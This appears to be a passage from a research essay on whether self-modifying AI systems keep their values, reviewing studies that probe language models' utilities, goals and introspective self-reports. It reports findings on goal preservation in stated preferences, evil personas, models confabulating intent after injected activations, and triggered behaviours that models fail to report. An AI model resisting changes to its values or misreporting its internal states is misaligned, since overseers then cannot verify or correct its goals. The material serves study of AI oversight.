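She can be sure if her variable meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means once she knows the variable, one part of the observations gives her no further information about another. The second is redundancy, which means she could work out the variable from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. She could work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, the details of one chunk give her no further information about the details of a distant one.

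The proof relies on the fact that Bob's variable also has to account for everything the parts have in common. Each part alone determines Alice's variable, so the parts have her variable in common, and Bob's must contain it. The redundancy condition is also necessary, because Bob could use one part of the observations as his latent variable, which is guaranteed to contain Alice's variable only if that part alone determines it.

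This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks of gas as its classical model, and fully explains what the chunks have in common, then the temperature is still a function of something in the quantum model. The theorem doesn't provide that function, so the agent would have to find it.

The delivery robot's goal is less secure. If the robot observes the two halves of a parcel separately, "intact" fails the redundancy condition, because a crack in one half doesn't show in the other and one undamaged half can't establish that the whole parcel is intact. "Intact" might still have a translation in the robot's next model, but this isn't guaranteed.

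Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers can sometimes merge separately trained neural networks. But their theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations, and agents often change their models because the old predictions were wrong, as when the agent in the corridor expected to reach the far end in three steps and it took four.

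## Reading values from a network's activations

The delivery robot couldn't tell from its own record whether it valued speed or intact parcels, because either value would have led to the same 100 choices. A researcher who infers a language model's values from its choices has a similar problem. But the researcher can also record the model's activations as it considers each option, and train a probe to find a pattern that tracks how much the model favours that option.

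### From choices to utilities

To train such a probe, researchers first need a number for how much the model favours each option. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) got these numbers by giving a model two outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and telling it to answer with the letter of the one it preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the answer. The study covered 23 models and 500 outcomes. Those outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the comparisons likely to be most informative.

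A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an option x as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability of preferring x to y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below z.

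Suppose a model can choose between writing a story, which has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and debugging a program, which has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model chooses the story with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the probability would be Φ(0.4), or about 66%. The formula also predicts choices between pairs that nobody has asked the model about. If filling in a spreadsheet has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the model should choose the story over the spreadsheet about 96% of the time.

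A program fits the utilities by adjusting the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are close to the observed frequencies. Adding 10 to every mean would not change the predictions, so a utility of −0.6 shows only that the model ranks spreadsheets below the other two tasks, not that it dislikes them.

### From activations to utilities

A linear probe predicts an option's utility by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding the results:

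predicted utility = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

For example, suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and b is 0.1. The predicted utility is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. Training finds weights that bring the predictions close to the utilities fitted from the model's choices. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and moving the activations in that direction raises the predicted utility.

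Mazeika and colleagues trained probes of this kind to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers concluded that the models represent utility internally.

This shows that the activations carry information about the model's preferences, but the information could be indirect. A description of a war activates concepts related to war. If the model usually ranks wars low, a probe could learn to give a low score to anything about war, even if nothing in the model represents how good or bad an outcome is.

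### Are the choices consistent enough?

We can learn about a model's values from a probe trained on utilities only if those utilities describe the model's choices well. Mazeika and colleagues looked for preference cycles like Omohundro's loop of three cities. If a model chose between each pair of options by flipping a coin, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

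Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate imagined futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the reversed preference was strong. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but it is only a stated preference about an imagined future, and they say it does not show that current models resist changes to their values.

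*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios, asking about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. The model's preferences had no cycles in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three scenarios, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of its choices.

These studies used fixed lists of options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options change by degrees. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a scale of seven. In an invented example, an injured dog might survive in constant pain at the bottom of the scale, survive with a limp in the middle and recover completely at the top. A model that prefers the dog with the limp to a pet parrot should also prefer the fully recovered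 dog to the parrot.

Ajayi and colleagues tested models on 100 ladders of outcomes, in which each rung is better than the one below. They compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and statement, they checked whether the model chose the ladder's outcome at least as often at each rung as at the one below. On average, 59.5% of these ladder-statement pairs passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The models could tell which rungs were better, since they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time when they compared two rungs directly.

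The test is strict, so the models may be more coherent than a 59.5% pass rate suggests beside Autenrieth's result. A curve has six steps and fails if any one goes down. If steps failed independently, each would have to hold about 92% of the time to produce this rate, because 0.917⁶ is about 0.595. One changed answer in 20 can make a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a ladder's rung usually helped predict choices held back from the analysis. The models therefore seem to have a real but rough ordering.

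The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that rejected every rung would have a flat curve and pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and notably flat curves, so its score may partly reflect a weak response to the ladders.

The medium version of GPT-5.4 scored higher on coherence than both the small and large versions. Without reasoning, the pass rates for the small, medium and large versions were 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning, they were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, but these figures are evidence against a general rule that larger models have more coherent values.

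The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, and most consistent about life and species. A probe would assign a utility to an outcome in any of these areas, but the models may have no stable ranking of outcomes involving religion.

### A preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices that models act on. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to these choices, then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

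The probe for Gemma has 5,376 weights, more than the number of training tasks, so it could have memorised the training data. To prevent this, Gilg and colleagues penalised large weights. They measured accuracy with the correlation r between predicted and fitted utilities, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 if there is no linear relationship. On new tasks, r was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as maths, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, r was 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

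As a control, they trained another probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. The encoder made none of the choices, so its probe measures how well a task's content alone predicts them. The probes on Gemma and Qwen were more accurate, and their advantage was larger on topics left out of the training data.

Accuracy also depended on the layer. In Gemma, r was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose to a plateau of roughly 0.83 between layers 26 and 35, and then declined slowly. The high figure at layer 2 suggests that simple features of the text account for much of the probe's success, since the network has done little processing by then.

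Better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same, because a probe that tracked only the content of the tasks would not follow the change. After a prompt such as "You adore cheese", shifts in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with shifts in the model's choices at about 0.95. In another test, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that subject showed the largest difference in the probe's score out of 50 tasks.

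The same direction also separated true statements from false ones in both models, so it may track something broader than a preference between tasks, such as whether the model treats a thing as good or acceptable.

### Adding the vector and taking it away

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At layer 23, this moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to about 99% at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The effect of the preference vector is very large, but the exact figures are exploratory because the researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results.

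Steering worked between layers 17 and 26, but the probe was most accurate at layer 32. Another experiment helps explain the difference. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order, then copied the activations at the marker that ends the user's message from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed more than half of the choices. Copying layer 35 had almost no effect, apparently because the model had already finished using those activations to choose, although a probe could still predict its preferences from them.

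The vector can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma makes nearly all the same choices without it. When Gilg and colleagues deleted that direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Deleting a random direction changed more choices. The researchers suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, though a single direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a part of the activations for its removal to matter.

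The probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering with the vector changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and other interventions may work better on models with Qwen's design. It still shows that an accurate probe need not find a direction that researchers can use to change choices.

### Whose preferences are they?

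A language model can take on a persona, a character whose words and choices it produces. By default, Gemma acts as a helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues also gave it prompts for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys suffering.

In one test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that fulfilled each request. Under the default persona, the probe scored the harmless versions higher by an average of 4.52. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15, whereas the control probe on the text encoder still scored the harmless ones higher, by 1.01. The reversal occurred only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the answer. On Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

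The probe had learned only from the default persona's choices, but it also predicted the other personas' preferences to some extent. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default persona's, so a probe that predicted only the default persona's preferences should have scored about the same. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's preferences, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those preferences.

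When a probe trained on one of the six prompted personas was applied to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the second persona's preferences and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. The personas share part of their representation of preferences, but someone who doesn't know which persona is active could easily misread the probe's output. The transfer may also be limited to prompted personas in some models, since it was close to zero on a version of Qwen that Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned to be sadistic.

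The shared part can still affect choices. The vector from the default persona steered all six other personas, and could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This is evidence against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended conversation, the same vector made the evil persona's answers more evil, while the default persona's answers stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

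The model seems to use the same preference vector for different personas. The vector represents how much the active persona favours a task, so its value changes when the persona does. We can read it to learn what the model will probably choose now, but not which persona will make the next choice.

This makes it hard to say that the vector holds the network's own values. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear sign of one. The default persona is the best candidate for the system's own values, because it is active whenever no prompt replaces it. The evil persona's preferences would count as the system's own only if they outlasted the role, like those of the villain at the water plant.

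### Probes for agents' goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions. A probe can't identify a goal that never varies, but the following experiments avoid this problem because their goals change from task to task.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked a coding model to write programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its long words. They found 122 attention heads (components that copy information from earlier parts of a text) whose output represents the next step. From that output, the model could describe the step in words more than 90% of the time, three tokens (words or pieces of words) before it began to write the code.

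They then copied the output into a run where the model was writing in another programming language, and the model usually carried out the copied step in that language. This is good evidence that the state represents what to do, not just the next characters to type.

The model repeatedly rereads the instructions and compares them with the code it has written so far, rather than storing the goal once and carrying it forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. The most lasting record of such a model's goal is the prompt, and editing the prompt would change the goal the next time the model reads it.

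In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes on a grid. A probe could find the goal's approximate position from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified the contents of 39.1% of squares, compared with 75.7% for a probe that was a small neural network. Results from a more powerful probe need more careful interpretation, because the probe may work out an answer that the model itself never computes.

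When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations in a single layer, the agent's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once. The agent also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys help players in many games. A probe for the goal square named in the prompt would not detect this attraction to keys.

Even a perfectly readable goal may have little control over behaviour. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes applying probes to two robot control systems that often went for the wrong object. The probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, so the failures did not come from losing that information.

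*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a small network to predict the behaviour of agents moving through a grid, without giving it the agents' subgoals in a prompt or as labels. Linear probes identified the agents' current subgoals with about 50% accuracy from the network's deeper layers, compared with 30% from earlier ones. But these subgoals belonged to the agents whose behaviour the network was predicting, not to the network itself.

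### When a state counts as a value

These results suggest four conditions for treating a state in a network as one of its values. A probe for the state should outperform control probes that use only the text. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison when predicting what an agent will need from memory, and limits its claims to prediction. The state should also predict the system's choices among new options, and changing the state should change those choices. Finally, the state should belong to the system rather than to a character or agent that the system describes.

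| Study | Beats controls | Predicts new choices | Changing it changes choices | Belongs to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Not shown by probe accuracy alone | Yes, for new comparisons | Not shown by probe accuracy | Unclear |
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma | Yes | Yes, including new topics | Yes when added, barely when removed | Depends on the persona |
| Gilg and colleagues, Qwen | Yes | Yes, including new topics | No clear effect | Depends on the persona |
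| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for new coding tasks | Yes | For the current task only |
| Arghal and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Only across all layers at once | For the current task only |

The studies by Autenrieth and by Ajayi and colleagues examined choices but not activations, so they do not test for an internal value. Their ladders could, however, test more strictly whether a probe predicts new choices. A probe trained on the original outcomes should assign each rung a higher utility than the one below it. If it did so even where the model's choices favored the lower rung, the probe might be tracking how good an outcome sounds rather than what the model would choose.

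The preference vector in Gemma comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but Gilg and colleagues tested it on choices between tasks such as stories and maths problems. In a self-modifying system, the value would also have to affect choices about modifications. Researchers could ask Gemma to choose between two sets of training examples for its successor, one that would make it more cautious and one that would make it bolder. They could then test whether the same vector predicts and steers that choice.

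## Whether a model's reports about itself come from its internal states

Researchers can train a probe to read from Gemma's activations how much it favours a task, or they can ask Gemma directly. Even if Gemma's answer is right, that doesn't show that it came from the state the probe reads. A self-modifying system that checks its values by answering questions about them before and after each rewrite has the same problem. If its answers don't come from the internal states that encode its values, they could stay the same while the values change.

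### True reports with the wrong cause

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The model may say this only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

A model can also learn about itself from its own output. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it keeps writing about bread. After a few sentences, the model may remark that it seems obsessed with bread. The remark is true, and the altered state caused it, but anyone reading the conversation could have made the same remark.

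Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the report is correct.
2. Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality: the state influences the report inside the network, without passing through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, and the report comes from this.

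The transformer example fails on grounding, and the bread example fails on internality. Metacognitive representation is harder to establish. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and finish with the word it was already inclined to say. Until it wrote that word, the network may not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey did not demonstrate such representations directly, but looked for indirect evidence by asking questions that the model could not answer just by being inclined to say a certain word.

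Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker definition, which requires only a relevant causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report. They discuss a model's report about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. A model that judged its temperature from how erratic its own writing was could meet their definition but would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. A self-modifying system that relied on this method could notice a change in its values only after acting on the new ones.

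### Concept injection

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey's method is called concept injection. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference, v, is a pattern that represents bread.
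2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network. Ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While the model processes the question and replies, add the pattern to its activations h at one layer, so that they become h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
4. Have another model check that the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought before mentioning bread, and names the concept correctly.
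5. Repeat the conversation without an injection, and count how often the model still claims to detect one.

The text is the same with and without the injection, so the model cannot tell from it whether a concept was injected or which one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected it at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models claimed to detect one.

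Most attempts failed. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the replies incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. The model also did much worse when it did not know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept.

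To test whether an injection simply makes yes answers more likely, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which its usual answer was no. The injections did not increase the rate of yes answers.

### Detection rates in other models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B.

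| Study | Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, by layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, by layer | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

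These rates cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different layers, strengths and concepts. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Lindsey ran the Claude tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results do not show how well that model or later ones would do.

A high detection rate means little without a low false-alarm rate. Macar and colleagues also tested Gemma before post-training, the training that turns a network into an assistant. It reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that did not, so its answers did not help distinguish the two.

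They then compared successive versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The ability first appeared after a stage that trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that stage, the detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate, and afterwards it was 9.8 points above it. Further experiments suggested that the contrast between better and worse answers produced the ability, since training on the better answers alone did not.

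The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected 0.3% of injections by default. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in AI models, it detected 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could therefore report much more than its default answers showed.

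### Noticing a change without reading it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that Qwen3-235B and Llama detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, they should sometimes have guessed another instrument when the researchers injected "trumpets".

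The models sometimes get the concept right because the injected pattern keeps pushing them towards the word while they write their replies. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the correct concept much less often. The timing of the guesses also supports this explanation, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

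This casts doubt on what Lindsey's 20% measures. A reply meets the test if the model claims to detect a thought and then names the concept, but the claim and the name could have different causes. *Latent Introspection* offers some contrary evidence, because its Qwen model could help identify a concept that researchers had injected only into an earlier part of the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald accept that traces of the concept persist, but point out that these traces could make the word more likely without the model recognising them as an injected thought.

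Even the detection claims need careful interpretation, because Qwen showed a large general tendency to agree. At many layers, injections made Qwen say yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, in 29% of trials, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the tendency to agree does not explain the whole effect.

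Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect injections into their activations in particular or anything unusual. Either ability would produce the same answers in an experiment with only normal and injected runs, so they added runs in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these runs as injections. Both models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference when given "the text was manipulated" as another possible answer.

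Singh and colleagues conclude that such experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense, which would require the network to represent facts about its own representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might detect injections reliably without monitoring the network's states as such.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal anomaly is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Their models could not locate injections of random patterns the same size as concept patterns, so size alone cannot explain the results.

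Which side is right depends partly on how much "introspection" should require. But on either view, a self-modifying system needs more than an anomaly detector, which can signal that something is wrong without identifying what.

### Reports that bypass the state

Changing a state and watching the report change may seem to prove that the state caused the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain why it does not. There are two possibilities:

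intervention → internal state → report

intervention → internal state, and separately, intervention → report

A model's report about its internal state can be accurate even if it doesn't depend on that state. Morris and Plunkett call this "causal bypassing". For example, a hint in a prompt may affect a model's reasoning and separately cause the model to mention the hint. Similarly, injecting "bread" may make a model say it is thinking about bread simply because the injection makes it talk about bread.

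Asking the model whether there was an injection at all is a better test. As Macar and colleagues summarise the argument, the pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so adding it should not push the model towards claiming there was one. This argument supports the detection results, but not the model's naming of the concept.

Training a model to describe itself can teach it to give correct reports that don't come from its internal states. Suppose developers reward a model for correctly reporting how strongly it favours each task, and it strongly favours maths. It could learn to answer "strongly" whenever the task is maths, without using the state that makes it choose maths. If a later modification removed that preference, the model might still report it.

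In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning does lead to causal bypassing. They instead altered the model's internal values and trained it to report the altered ones. In the maths example, developers would lower the model's preference for a maths task without changing the task's description, and reward the model for reporting the lower preference. A model that relied on a rule linking maths to "strongly" would then give the wrong report. Tang and colleagues found that their method made reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data. To use it, developers must first find the internal value they want the model to report.

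### What a model knows that an observer does not

Privileged access means that a model can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same text could not. Concept injection tests for this by changing the model's internal activations while keeping the text the same. Other experiments try to show it by comparing how well different models predict one model's behaviour.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict things such as the fifth word of their own reply, without reasoning in writing first. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. GPT-5.2 also predicted how it would resolve ethical dilemmas after extended reasoning, and these predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were.

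These results could arise without self-inspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that models differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, which could make a model better at predicting itself. A model might predict its own fifth word correctly because it processes the request the same way when predicting as when answering. Asking GPT-5.2 to predict its considered choice may also have made it weigh the dilemma more carefully than asking it for an answer.

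Singh and colleagues found a different problem in experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from examples to sort sentences by a property of the models' own activations. The models could have been sorting the sentences by meaning instead. A probe given only the initial representations of the words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues defined the property so that it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell to roughly what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

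### How a network detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced, layer by layer, how Gemma detects injected concepts. They found internal features, which they call "gates", that promote the answer "No" and are most active when no concept is injected. An injected concept activates many other features, called "evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection. These suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes".

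They tested this by intervening on the gates. Gemma detected 39.5% of injections under the stronger setting they used. When they returned the gates to their normal activity but left the injection in place, the detection rate fell to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept relied mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

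Gemma's habit of answering "No" seems to hide part of the ability. Removing a pattern of activations that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations. Adding it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts absent from the vector's training, without increasing false alarms.

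Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten labeled words and asked the model for that word's label, rather than for a yes-or-no answer. The model was told to answer "none" if nothing had changed. The three models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, chose the correct position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The Llama model also named a position in 37% of trials with no injection.

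Two groups of attention heads controlled the answers. "Gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model named any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. Zou and colleagues combined gate activity from an injection at one word with router activity from an injection at another. The models named the word that the router activity came from in about 38% to 40% of trials, and the word that the gate activity came from in 3% to 5%.

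Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much. Both studies can be right, because Zou and colleagues injected the concept at one word, so attention heads had to carry it to the place where the model answered.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how hard the information is to read. As OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, they injected a pattern four times the size of a typical activation into one of them, then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe on its activations.

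| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1%, equal to chance |
| Released model before post-training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a researcher's probe could easily read the information, but the model did not report it. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. Even so, it shows that a probe can read a state before the network can report it.

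The same probe was right 37.2% of the time on a network with random weights, where chance is 11.1%. An injection therefore leaves a trace that passes through even an untrained network, and a model that learns to report this trace has learned to use a signal that was already easy to find. The released model's success also depended on where the pattern was injected. When Rubin and colleagues injected it six layers later, the model named the correct sentence in only 37.7% of trials.

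### Why a value is harder to report than an injection

These experiments give good evidence that some models can detect and sometimes locate a sudden change in their activations, even when the text gives no sign of it. The evidence that they can identify the content of the change is much weaker.

A value also differs from an injection because it is part of how the model normally works, so the mechanisms that detect injections could miss it. Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising whether an internal state is consistent with the rest of the context. An injected "bread" concept stands out because nothing in the conversation concerns bread. But suppose fine-tuning turns a cautious model into a bold one. Boldness is then present whenever the new version makes a risky choice, and nothing in the conversation conflicts with it. The model has no copy of its earlier activations to compare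 with its current ones, so an anomaly detector might have nothing to detect.

A model may even treat a state that someone else inserted as its own. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but he filled in the answer "bread" himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it called the answer an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before the answer. This time Opus 4.1 said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason.

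The result is some of the best evidence that a model's reports can depend on its earlier internal states. It also suggests a risk in self-modification. If a faulty rewrite gave a system a new goal, the system could check its internal state, find that goal, and sincerely report that it had intended its actions all along. The report would be accurate about its present goal but would not reveal that the goal had changed.

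Values may also be more spread out than an injected pattern. Gemma made almost all the same choices after researchers deleted its preference vector, so an accurate report of its preferences might have to combine many weaker signals. None of the injection experiments tested whether a model can report its preferences accurately. Researchers could test this by changing a state that affects Gemma's choices between tasks, then checking whether its description of its preferences changes to match. Lederman and Mahowald caution that knowing one's own preferences may rely on different mechanisms from detecting injected thoughts.

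## What a network needs in order to report its own preferences

Fine-tuning is closer than concept injection to what a self-modifying system would do, because it changes the model's weights and not just its activations during a conversation. Researchers can fine-tune a model to have a preference without describing that preference to it, and then ask the model what it prefers.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices without describing the choices that way. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could then state with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, although nothing in the conversation indicated which they were. But a model might do this without examining itself, if learning to make risky choices also taught it to call itself risk-seeking.

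Plunkett and colleagues asked for more precise reports. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. They gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for a character.

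The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind GPT-4o's choices and 0.50 with those behind GPT-4o-mini's, so the reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the weights. The original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights, so general knowledge about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

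Training the models on correct reports made their own reports more accurate. After seeing the right answers for half of the characters, they reported the weights for the other half with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

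The experiment did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have separately changed how a model chooses for him and how it describes his tastes, a possibility called causal bypassing.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning a minimal add-on to a single layer was enough for a model to describe its new behaviour. Models were less able to do this when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. A self-modifying system might therefore fail to report a value that it acts on only in rare circumstances.

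### Target, behavioural and reported weights

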